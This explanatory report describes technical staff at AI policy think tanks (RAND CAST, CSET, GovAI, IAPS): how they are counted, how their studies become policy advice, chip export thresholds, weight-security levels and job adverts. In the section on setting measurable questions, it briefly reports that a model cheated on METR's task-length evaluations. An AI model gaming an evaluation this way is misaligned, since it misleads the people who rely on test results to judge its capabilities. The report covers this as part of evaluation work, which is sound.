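# Engineers and other technical staff in AI policy think tanks

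## Who the technical staff are and how the centres came to employ them

A policy think tank studies public problems and advises the people who decide what to do about them. Its staff write reports, brief officials, testify to legislatures, comment on proposed regulations and occasionally draft rules for others to adopt. Each of these is a policy output, meaning work intended to inform a decision by government or industry. Over the past decade, several think tanks have begun working on artificial intelligence, and some now employ software engineers, security specialists and data scientists alongside their policy researchers.

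Most of the examples come from four centres. The RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) belongs to RAND, a large American research organisation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University in Washington. GovAI has offices in London and Washington, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a smaller think tank focused on the United States.

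Their readers are mostly decision-makers. IAPS names Congress, the executive branch, industry, academia and civil society as its audience in *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*. Some of the work also goes directly to AI companies. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its researchers gave developers feedback on the safety frameworks that set out how much risk a company will accept from its own models.

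The money comes from sponsors who commission research and from donors who support it more freely. RAND as a whole works for US government agencies, allied governments, foundations and private companies, and uses philanthropy for questions that its clients cannot or will not take on. The AI centres rely more on donors. RAND describes much of CAST's research as independently initiated and donor-supported, and IAPS accepts nothing from for-profit organisations. Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, paid for CSET's launch and supports GovAI. Its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a recommended grant of about $2.9 million for salaries and other running costs at IAPS.

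### What technical staff do

Technical staff are people whom a policy centre hires for skill in engineering, computing, security or data. The definition cannot depend on job titles because the centres use them so differently, as the staff lists below show.

Much of the work concerns compute, meaning the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), compute attracts policymakers because outsiders can detect and measure it, sellers can withhold it from particular buyers, and very few firms produce the hardware. Governments regulate it through export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods, such as advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. Someone advising on those rules needs to know what a given chip can do and whether a buyer could get the same result another way.

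A second body of work concerns the models themselves. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so protecting them is first a job for security engineers, then for lawyers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. If a government wants to know whether a model could help a novice carry out a cyberattack, somebody must design the test, build the software that runs it and judge whether the result is meaningful.

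The posts that come out of all this fall roughly into three kinds.

- **Engineers who build and test.** Their immediate product is a working system or a test result. In RAND's *AI Security Engineer*, an advertisement for CAST, the centre sought people to build, deploy and monitor cloud systems holding sensitive data for its AI security and biosecurity teams. An earlier notice, RAND's *AI Evaluations Research Associate*, offered a mix of research projects and engineering on a team that measures AI capabilities.
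- **Researchers with technical training who mainly write.** They use what they know about models or chips to produce reports and memos. Dave Banerjee of IAPS, for instance, went through a training programme for alignment research engineers (people who do the programming for research on making AI behave as intended) and now works on AI security and governance in the institute's compute policy team.
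- **Data staff who build datasets and tools.** They collect, clean and maintain information that colleagues and outside readers then use. CSET employs several of them on its Emerging Technology Observatory, a project that publishes data tools on emerging technologies.

A single job can span these categories. RAND advertised for a senior lead to run CAST's AI security work, a portfolio of two teams with more than 15 researchers in total. The duties ranged from work on threat models and evaluation tools to briefing senior officials.

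### How the centres grew

Think tanks have long employed engineers, and RAND started with them. According to RAND's *Our History*, the US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to retain the civilian mathematicians and engineers who had worked on the war. The project's first publication, *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), was a satellite study produced in Douglas's Engineering Division. RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948.

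CSET opened in early 2019 as a centre for AI and national security. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Matheny argued in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply, and that technologists and policymakers tended to miss the details of each other's fields. Open Philanthropy funded the centre with $55 million over five years.

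Data work was central to what CSET did with the money. In August 2021, CSET announced that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 had passed $100 million. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, described a model in which researchers drew on large data holdings from many sources and did not depend on short-term project deliverables. The freedom from short-term deliverables probably matters as much as the data. People take months or years to assemble a dataset, and they have to start before anyone knows which policy questions it will help to answer. A centre funded one commissioned report at a time would find it hard to pay them.

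GovAI dates its founding to 2016 at Yale University (GovAI, 2026). It later worked within the University of Oxford, then relaunched as a nonprofit, and in 2024 separated from Effective Ventures, the charity that had handled its finances and administration. It puts much of its effort into training people for the field, as well as into research. Including visiting posts, it grew from about 20 full-time staff to 30 during 2024 and to 40 by the end of 2025. The research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, while annual spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million, some of it on a new London office.

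On 13 November 2026 GovAI announced a permanent office in Washington. It hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens in the coming years. The announcement gives no breakdown of the planned posts, so it is unclear whether they include engineers. It highlights recent work on jobs, data centre costs, military adoption of AI and power grid security, which calls for economists and defence specialists at least as much as programmers.

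IAPS began as a team inside Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and other institutions. *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team* (Aird, Acharya, Guest and colleagues, 2023) described a group of 11 that wanted to connect the technical and policy worlds and had just narrowed its work to four subjects: compute, China, the conduct of AI companies, and US regulation. Each subject had a subteam of one to three people. On the two-person compute subteam, one member studied how export controls affected Chinese access to chips and the other studied mechanisms built into the chips. The team used technical knowledge in its policy writing from the start and had nothing like an engineering department.

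Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced the team's new identity as a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), though Rethink Priorities is still its legal and administrative parent. IAPS's own version of the statement, published under the same title, claimed expertise on frontier models and the hardware they run on. It listed three teams: AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. The institute's present areas are frontier security, compute policy and international strategy. Its subjects now include technical means of enforcing export controls and research on making AI secure enough for high-stakes uses, so the technical share of its agenda seems to have grown.

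RAND formed CAST on 1 October 2025 by merging two centres. The Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) studied how AI and biotechnology change international competition and threats. TASP's founding director, Jeff Alstott, had worked on technology policy at the White House and in the intelligence community, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025). The other centre, the Meselson Center, focused on biological threats and emerging technologies.

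CAST's founding director, Sella Nevo, is an engineer by background. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) introduces Nevo as an information security specialist who previously led a team at Google that applied machine learning to problems such as flood forecasting. In the interview, Nevo describes the centre as a meeting point for technologists, national security officials and policy people, and says its work on AI evaluations began about three years earlier, when the models "couldn't really do much".

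RAND now lists eight research areas for CAST:

- AI security, including the protection of advanced systems and the study of their hacking abilities;
- compute, both how much frontier AI needs and how governments can use it as an instrument of policy;
- AI and energy;
- AIxBio, the overlap of AI and biotechnology, where CAST runs an evaluation initiative called Canary with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models;
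- bioresilience, which covers detecting outbreaks and protecting people and infrastructure from them;
- mirror biology, the study of hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which could endanger existing life;
- technology policy and governance, where staff develop and criticise specific legal options;
- AI analysts, software meant to carry out some of the centre's own research.

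Several of these require people who can build and run things. Others are closer to conventional policy analysis, and much of the biology work has little to do with computing, so CAST's headcount includes people who are not AI engineers.

### How many there are

No centre publishes a figure for its technical staff. What the centres do publish are totals and job titles.

The totals for CAST come from job advertisements. RAND's *AI / Bio Research Project Manager for CAST (Term)* describes a centre of more than 75 people, and RAND's *Associate Director of Operations, CAST* gives about 75 full-time staff, with 10 operations and administrative staff reporting to the advertised post. RAND's *Staff* lists only eight leaders, so the rest cannot be classified. CSET and GovAI publish full staff lists with job titles. CSET's *Our Team* had 56 entries in July 2026, seven of them non-resident fellows or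 affiliates, and GovAI's *Team* had 60 names in late November, with outside affiliates listed separately.

| Centre | Latest available size | Staff with an engineering or data title |
|---|---|---|
| RAND CAST | about 75 | no public breakdown |
| CSET | 49, without non-residents and affiliates | 11 |
| GovAI | 60, without affiliates | 0 |
| IAPS | no current total; 11 in the 2023 team | no public breakdown |

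CSET's 11 technical staff are three engineers, two data scientists, four data research analysts and the two directors who run data science and research. They make up a little over a fifth of the resident staff, and only the three engineers have titles that suggest they build software. The count probably misses some people who are technical staff in the wider sense. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who works on CSET's CyberAI Project, and Stephanie Batalis, who works on biotechnology, are both research fellows, a title that doesn't indicate whether the holder can write code.

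GovAI's count of zero needs the same caution. Of its 60 people, 23 are research fellows or research scholars, and many of the others work in operations, hiring or communications. Yet GovAI has published on what it calls technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools for governing AI effectively, and has supported visiting scholars in that area. Some of the 23 may well have technical training, but they would not appear as engineers because GovAI hires them to do research and write it up.

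A less detailed outside estimate from September 2025 put the number of people working on AI safety at about 1,100, including 20 full-time staff at CSET and 40 at GovAI. It left out RAND. The compiler found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. For policy organisations, the compiler also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. This may explain why the CSET figure is less than half the number of people CSET lists, while the GovAI figure matches GovAI's own total for the end of 2025.

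Readers of the estimate raised objections that affect both numbers. One said that it missed the many people who do such work outside organisations focused on AI safety, and that the figure for their own centre should have been nearer 18 than 10. Another, from a Cambridge research centre credited with 25 staff, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Some counts were therefore too low and others too high, so no simple correction would fix the totals.

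For anyone counting engineers, though, the estimate's categories are a bigger problem than its totals. It classed CSET and GovAI as "non-technical" organisations and counted everyone there as non-technical staff. That would include a machine learning engineer at CSET. The compiler split the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, into 50 technical and 25 non-technical, but did not split the think tanks' staff. Doing so would require knowing what each person was hired to do, and that information is not public for CAST, which is the largest of the four centres and advertises most plainly for engineers.

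## How a technical study becomes policy advice

A technical study usually becomes policy advice in six steps. Someone sets a question, and the team turns it into something measurable. The team then gets access to models, hardware or data, does the work, sends it to reviewers, and briefs the people who will decide. Mistakes in the early steps tend to do the most harm, because even a careful experiment produces bad advice if it measures the wrong quantity.

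### The six steps

Some questions come from government. When the White House science office asked for input on its AI Action Plan, CSET sent recommendations on the AI workforce, illicit technology transfer and competition. In October 2024, METR commented on a Commerce Department proposal for reporting requirements on advanced models and computing clusters. Other questions come from within the think tank, as in much of CAST's research. Officials are waiting to read responses to a consultation, but it often closes before staff could build a new test, so they have to draw on work they already have. A team that picks its own question has time for an experiment, but may finish it after the relevant decision.

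Officials' questions are usually too broad to test. "Is AI-written code safe?" has no single answer, so the team must choose something it can measure instead, such as the share of programs in which a checking tool finds a bug. That measure can stop reflecting the original concern. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in existing tests were no longer informative. Models can also cheat. According to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026), METR tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Whether a rule with a threshold of, say, 100 hours applied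 to the model would depend on how cheating was scored. Measurement is probably getting more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the capabilities they track are becoming harder to measure.

Access involves a trade-off between what researchers can see and what they can publish. Anyone can test a public model, but evidence about a company's internal work requires the company's cooperation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually high access and let it freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A more common failure is to test whatever is available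 and let readers assume that the result applies to everything else. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) ran three of their five models on their own machines, so they could use only the smallest versions of those three, but they acknowledged that a software company would probably use a much larger model.

Once the work is running, someone has to grade the output. Experts are slow and expensive, and automated graders make mistakes. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded that they needed to study their grader's accuracy more rigorously before judging its effectiveness. Mundane faults can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. *Five Things* describes a RAND test in which Grok, xAI's model, did badly mostly because it did not recognise that it could use ordinary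 processors instead of graphics chips, a mistake that a human user could have corrected quickly.

Choosing reviewers means balancing knowledge of the subject against distance from the work. Specialists in a small field have often worked together, but someone from outside the field may miss a technical error. Two recent efforts try to make outside checking easier. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what AI developers should disclose about their chemical and biological evaluations, including how the results inform decisions. AEF-1, a checklist from a group of institutions that includes METR and GovAI, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. Neither can replace a reviewer who questions the conclusions drawn from the results as well as the method. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking,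 as scientific journal clubs do, what the researchers measured and what claims that supports.

The last step is explaining the findings so that people without technical training can act on them. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* records briefings to a technical advisory committee on export controls and to staff at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. CSET issued a short sheet, *Key Takeaways from "Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code"*, alongside its longer report. The main decision is how much to cut, and staff usually cut the conditions under which a number holds. Some centres add a stage for working out what to do about a finding. For RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026), CAST and the organisation Helena brought 22 researchers, industry leaders and biosecurity experts to Washington to work in small teams on mitigations.

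A tool can also serve as the briefing, as with CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, which lets policy readers look up research trends without writing a query. The trends come from a collection of research papers that CSET merges from six sources and documents publicly. Ji and colleagues used that collection to show that the number of papers on code generation more than doubled from 2022 to 2023, but they warned that the 2023 count might be too low because some records arrive late. A reader who looks only at a chart could easily miss such a warning, so the documentation matters as much as the chart.

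### Testing AI models

CSET's study of AI-generated code began with a broad worry about cybersecurity. Programmers were quickly adopting AI coding tools, and earlier studies of the code's security used such different methods that their results couldn't be combined. Ji and colleagues narrowed the question to how often different models produce insecure code when given prompts likely to elicit bugs. Two of the four authors were technical staff, a data scientist and a data research analyst.

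The researchers tested five models in the versions available in early 2024. Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The other three were small models that anyone can download: the general-purpose Mistral 7B Instruct and two models specialized for coding, WizardCoder 7B and Code Llama 7B Instruct. They gave each model the same 67 prompts for programs in C, a language in which mistakes in handling memory are common. The prompts came from a public set written to provoke well-known weaknesses. The researchers then ran the code through ESBMC, an open-source checker that searches for ways a program could break a safety rule, such as by reading past the end of an array.

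About 48% of the snippets compiled but had at least one bug that the checker detected. About 30% passed, and the rest did not compile or gave no clear result. Every model produced buggy code for at least 40% of the prompts. The most common bugs involved memory, and some were of a kind that attackers can exploit.

Ji and colleagues describe the result as a rough upper bound on the insecure code that models produce with minimal intervention, which is only partly right. The prompts were meant to elicit faulty code, so the figure should be higher than it would be in ordinary work. But roughly 22% of the snippets received no verdict, and some of those may be insecure too, so even on these prompts the true share could be anywhere from 48% to about 70%. The results are also a poor basis for ranking the models, because Mistral often wrote a single function where the checker required a complete program,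 and such a function could be correct and still fail to compile.

The recommendations do not depend much on the exact percentage. Ji and colleagues argued that users alone should not be responsible for secure code. They said developers should remove known vulnerable code from training data and test models for security as well as function, and that public leaderboards should also rank models on security. They wanted two US agencies, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards body NIST, to lead in extending existing "secure by design" principles to these models.

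The study's measurements are now out of date, but the case for testing security separately from function has held up better. A later test by Veracode, which sells software security services, covered 80 coding tasks and more than 100 models, and found security flaws in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). TechNave's *This study reveals that almost half of AI-generated code has security issues*, apparently about the same research, adds that newer and larger models did no better than older or smaller ones. The 48% and 45% figures don't show a trend, since the tasks and checks differed, and neither figure describes the models that programmers use at the end of 2026.

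Biology is the other main subject of model testing at these centres. CAST's Canary initiative aims to evaluate frontier models before release, but its web page, RAND's *Canary*, lists no published evaluations. The clearest public example of the approach is an index of AI-enabled biological tools (specialised programs for jobs such as designing proteins) that RAND produced in 2025 with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The team surveyed more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries, selected 57 at the frontier of capability, and assessed their capabilities, ease of misuse, accessibility and technological maturity. It rated 13 red, meaning a high priority for risk mitigation, and 15 amber, meaning they need case-by-case review.

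The index replaces a vague concern about AI and biology with a list of tools short enough for a funder or regulator to work through. Many of the highest-risk tools are already fully open source, so restricting access now would have limited effect. The recommendations therefore include assessing tools before release, funding safeguards, and updating the index regularly.

CAST then used the index to choose what to test. The biological tools usually require expertise. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* whether general-purpose AI agents could make up for a lack of it. They gave agents built on seven models 61 questions, each in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and ran every question three times. Many models scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. All did worse on questions set within a realistic project,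 but these were different questions, so the added context may not explain the whole drop. In two case studies with high-priority tools, agents could carry out basic operations but most were inconsistent.

Several features of the study limit what an official should conclude from it. The team worked entirely on computers and did not check whether any design would function in a laboratory. Commercial models frequently refused the riskier tasks, so a low score could reflect a safeguard rather than a lack of skill. The evidence supports little beyond Lee and colleagues' conclusion that agents may make the tools easier for non-experts to use and that more targeted testing is warranted. Their reviewers included Sana Zakaria, who knew the subject well but was also close to it, having helped produce the index on which the test relied.

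Findings about what AI models can do can go out of date. A 2025 laboratory study found that AI models did not help novices with virus work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Newer models gave more accurate advice. An official would therefore have been wrong to treat the original result as proof that the need for hands-on skill would always protect against misuse.

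### Protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) addresses a question that no laboratory test could settle, which is how much security an AI company needs and against whom. It draws on the literature and on interviews with 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 people who worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security.

The team first defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. It then listed 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine groups that ranged from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. A method was included if there was evidence of its real-world use, if several experts said it had been used, or if most of those who commented agreed that it was new but likely.

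Experts next scored how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company. The published scores are rough averages, which the team adjusted through further rounds of comment and workshops. The team then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the matching attacker had a score above 1. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the stronger two, so defences against them belong at level 4 or 5. The team modified the results after further expert advice, so the scores alone do not determine the levels.

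| Security level | Attackers that the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level has a list of measures. SL1 includes multifactor authentication, and SL2 adds mandatory outside security reviews. At SL3, staff may access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system.

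The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. The upper levels, which matter most for national security, are therefore based on the judgements they agreed on least. RAND also warned that the scores may understate the danger, because many state operations never become public. The study's two peer reviewers came from RAND and from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security.

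RAND promoted the report to policy readers in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), but AI companies were the more immediate users. Several had already promised to increase security as their models became more dangerous, without giving concrete details. Google DeepMind adopted the levels in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability. The document specified that this meant the principles behind the levels, not RAND's lists of measures, so two companies could cite the same level and do different things. RAND itself had said that the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It has since extended its own framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are harder to contain because they also exist in documents and people's heads.

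### Setting a threshold for chips

With export controls, the measurement itself can become law. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The main test covered chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a performance score of at least 4,800, which is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

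Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link ran at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both of the rule's conditions and needed a licence. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. It did not need a licence because it met only one condition. The slower link made large groups of chips somewhat less efficient, but each chip could calculate as fast as before.

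In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to trigger the controls, which now covered the A800. The department also added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip, to stop companies avoiding the limit by selling more and smaller chips, and set lower thresholds for some less powerful products. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds of 2,400. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, this time citing its memory and link speeds.

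In January 2026 the department loosened its policy, replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China that scored below 21,000 and had memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Unlike the earlier thresholds, which determined which chips needed a licence, the new ones determined which applications had a realistic chance of approval. How much computing power to let China buy was a political decision, although engineers could calculate where any chip fell relative to the thresholds.

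A threshold also does nothing about chip smuggling, the subject of much of IAPS's compute work. *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (2023), by Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of IAPS, examined possible smuggling routes and proposed a chip registry with random inspections. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. This range suggests that the problem is large enough to justify enforcement, but that records are too poor to show whether enforcement is working.

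IAPS has also studied how a chip could report its own location. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described a check in which a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delays can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip that a smuggler cannot extract, and it does not show who is using the chip.

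Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export. This requirement clearly overlaps with IAPS's proposal, but others were promoting the same idea in Washington, so the overlap alone does not show how much the institute's work contributed.

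## Why centres hire engineers and what they ask of them

Centres and their advisers usually give three reasons for hiring engineers: policies often fail on technical details, governments have too few people who can check what AI companies tell them, and some agencies now pay outside organisations to run tests.

### The reasons for hiring

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), which has a GovAI researcher among its four authors, is an early statement of the case. It compares what each of five policy documents required with what researchers could actually do. The documents are the EU's AI Act, the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media such as deepfakes.

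AI policies often set requirements before the tools to meet or enforce them existed. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission about any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but in 2024 nobody had a way to verify whether a company was training a large model. EU and US policy both called for tests of dangerous capabilities, although for many risks no such test existed. Chinese rules required companies to keep their algorithms in line with "mainstream values", which no known technique could guarantee.

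*Technical governance*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, now makes much the same argument about chips. It notes that in January 2026 the US House voted 369–22 to stop companies from getting round export controls by using restricted chips remotely through the cloud. Politicians easily agreed on the aim, but whether a rule achieves it depends on details such as how it defines a high-performance chip, as Nvidia's redesigned products had already shown.

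The argument about checking companies' claims is that a regulator who doesn't know how developers work will struggle to spot violations. Reuel and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 crashes, before which staff at the Federal Aviation Administration had wrongly classed a piece of flight software as low-risk and so given it less scrutiny. The example supports their case less than it seems to, because the people who misjudged the software were engineers who didn't fully understand this particular system. Hiring people with general technical training would not necessarily have prevented the mistake.

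Governments also struggle to recruit the right people. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out that many AI experts hold stock options or similar interests that could conflict with government work, and that selling them makes little sense for a short appointment. Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge applicants quickly.

This is mainly an argument for putting engineers in government. A think tank cannot inspect a company or enforce a rule, and Reuel and colleagues mention think tanks only as one of several places where researchers could help. But a think tank can develop tests and propose definitions. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, itself a think tank, estimated the cost of properly staffing CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It kept some of its estimates low because people outside government could do much of the work on new evaluations.

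Some think tanks can hire technical staff whom the government cannot, including foreigners and people who want to keep their shares. This is a more plausible advantage than higher pay, which probably isn't what attracts these people. The Institute for Progress assumed an average technical salary of $195,200 at CAISI, while the midpoint of RAND's range for a senior cyber testing post is about $204,000.

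Commissioned testing is the most concrete of the three reasons. In early 2026, RAND advertised for a research lead to run a team that would measure how well AI models perform each stage of a cyberattack, and told applicants that government agencies would commission many of the evaluations directly. An agency that pays for a working test needs someone who can build it, which a policy researcher cannot do. This reason applies only to centres that take such commissions. A centre funded by donations has more freedom to decide whether it needs engineers at all.

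### How scarce they are

80,000 Hours says there are far more openings for technical people in policy than qualified applicants, but gives no count of either. It works to steer people into such careers, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports several of the centres that hire them. Reuel and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65% joined the private sector. Those figures come from a 2017 source, however, and don't measure how many government posts stayed empty.

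A May 2026 review of published material on AI safety hiring found surprisingly little about governance jobs. The fullest public account of what employers wanted dated from 2023. The reviewer relied partly on unpublished evidence to claim that organisations need people with both technical and policy skills. That evidence also showed demand for experienced political operators, which most engineers are not. At least a few governance fellowships received plenty of applications but left places unfilled. Suitable applicants may be rare, or the organisers may have been too strict.

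Seniority seems to matter more than headcount. Interviews in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety found a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, so organisations hired only people who could already work with little help. The interviews covered the whole field, not just think tanks, but the findings match the adverts, where the hardest requirements to meet are about experience.

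In the US government, CAISI advertised for technical staff under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". Yet at the end of September 2026 NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's newer name, listed six teams, none of them hiring. Money may be part of the explanation. The Institute for Progress estimated that the centre had a budget of about $15 million and would need $84 million to do everything that the White House's AI Action Plan gave it. That estimate comes from an organisation arguing for more funding. Training more engineers would help with a shortage of candidates but not with a shortage of paid posts.

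Demand at any one think tank is also uneven. CSET's openings in autumn 2026 included leads for two research teams and a part-time recruiter, but no data or software jobs. There is therefore fairly good evidence of a shortage of people who can lead security or evaluation work, but only weak evidence of a shortage of recent computing graduates.

### What the adverts ask for

The posts below range from running a test team to writing policy papers. Two are clearly engineering jobs. RAND sought a security and biosecurity engineer, and CSET's *Data Scientist* would maintain large datasets and improve tools such as the centre's map of scientific research. CSET also advertised for a data research analyst, whom it described as a bridge between its data and analysis teams. The other two posts, RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) and IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, are research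 jobs that call for technical knowledge.

| Post and date | Main skills | Degree and experience | Sample | Term | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND research lead, AI cyber testing, early 2026 | programming, offensive security, management | PhD + 3 years, master's + 6 or bachelor's + 8; six years of technical work and six of technical management | code or writing | two or three years (the advert gives both) | $146,200–$261,400 |
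| RAND security and biosecurity engineer, May 2026 | backend or data engineering, cloud systems | PhD, master's + 3 years or bachelor's + 5 | none listed | three years | $118,500–$261,400 |
| RAND policy resident, April 2026 | policy research, technical literacy, writing | PhD, master's + 3 years or bachelor's + 5 | writing | three years | $110,900–$183,300 |
| CSET data scientist, June 2026 | SQL, Python, cloud systems | quantitative bachelor's + 2 years | code, then a take-home exercise | none listed | $120,000–$145,000 |
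| CSET data research analyst, September 2025 | SQL, Python, charts, writing | any bachelor's + 3 to 5 years | code and writing | none listed | $75,000–$90,000 |
| IAPS frontier security researcher, September 2026 | knowledge of AI safety and frontier models, risk analysis, writing | none listed | none listed; possible paid skills test | one year, may become permanent | $71,000–$200,000 |

RAND would consider candidates for the research lead role with a degree in political science or international relations, provided they could program and had experience with simulated attacks or developing offensive cyber tools. It accepted a paper in place of code, probably because the lead would spend much of the time directing engineers and explaining their results. RAND preferred candidates who could get a security clearance but did not require it.

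The policy resident needs to understand what AI systems can do, where they fail and what hardware they depend on. RAND preferred but did not require enough familiarity with software to work well with engineers, so someone who has never built anything could get the job. It named degrees in subjects such as public policy, economics and law. A computer scientist could apply under "or similar", but would have to show experience of policy research.

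RAND pays more for technical skill. Its research lead and policy resident adverts set the same education and experience requirements for the specialist grade, but the technical post pays about 16% more at both ends of the range ($146,200 to $211,900, compared with $126,400 to $183,300). CSET doesn't seem to pay a similar premium for people who can both code and write. Applicants for its analyst post must submit samples of both, yet the post pays much less than the data scientist post and requires more years of work experience. The comparison is rough, since the analyst needs less programming experience and the adverts are nine months apart. Still, CSET would probably pay more for people with both skills if they were as scarce as recruiters suggest.

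At IAPS, being technical mostly means being able to follow and use technical ideas. IAPS wanted fluency in subjects such as evaluations and AI control (methods for limiting harm from an untrustworthy model), or proof that the candidate could learn a new technical field quickly. It valued this above national security experience and did not ask for programming. CSET similarly asks that its *Frontier AI Research Lead* be comfortable interpreting technical research on subjects such as large language models.

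### What each selection stage can show

A code sample shows whether a candidate writes programs that other people can read and maintain, but not whether they can choose a useful question. CSET also gives a take-home exercise to applicants who get past a phone call, so it can compare them on the same task. Code samples and take-home exercises are less informative than they used to be, because AI models can now do much of the programming. A centre would probably learn more by asking candidates why they made their choices and what would break if the data changed. CAISI asks applicants to certify that they wrote their answers to its narrative questions without AI, but it doesn't score those answers.

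Writing samples have a similar weakness. A good sample shows whether the writer can explain a finding to someone outside the field and say how far to trust it, but not how long the work took or how much an editor improved it. If a paper has several authors, it is also hard to tell what the applicant contributed. For its analyst post, CSET preferred policy research that the applicant had written alone.

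Paid work tests resemble the job more closely. Candidates get an unfamiliar problem and limited time, so the employer sees what they leave out as well as what they know. The selection process in GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* starts with a written application and an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes, followed by the work test, an interview and reference checks. The reasoning test may help people with thin CVs, but it doesn't measure whether they can judge which policies are feasible, one of the qualities GovAI says it looks for. References can cover things that a short test misses, such as how someone responds to criticism over several months.

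IAPS uses a structured interview, in which each candidate normally gets the same questions, and asks applicants not to send cover letters or request meetings with staff involved in hiring. These rules reduce the advantage of knowing someone at the institute. But the September round was closed, and IAPS asked readers to share the advert with strong candidates instead of posting it publicly, so a newcomer without contacts could easily have missed it.

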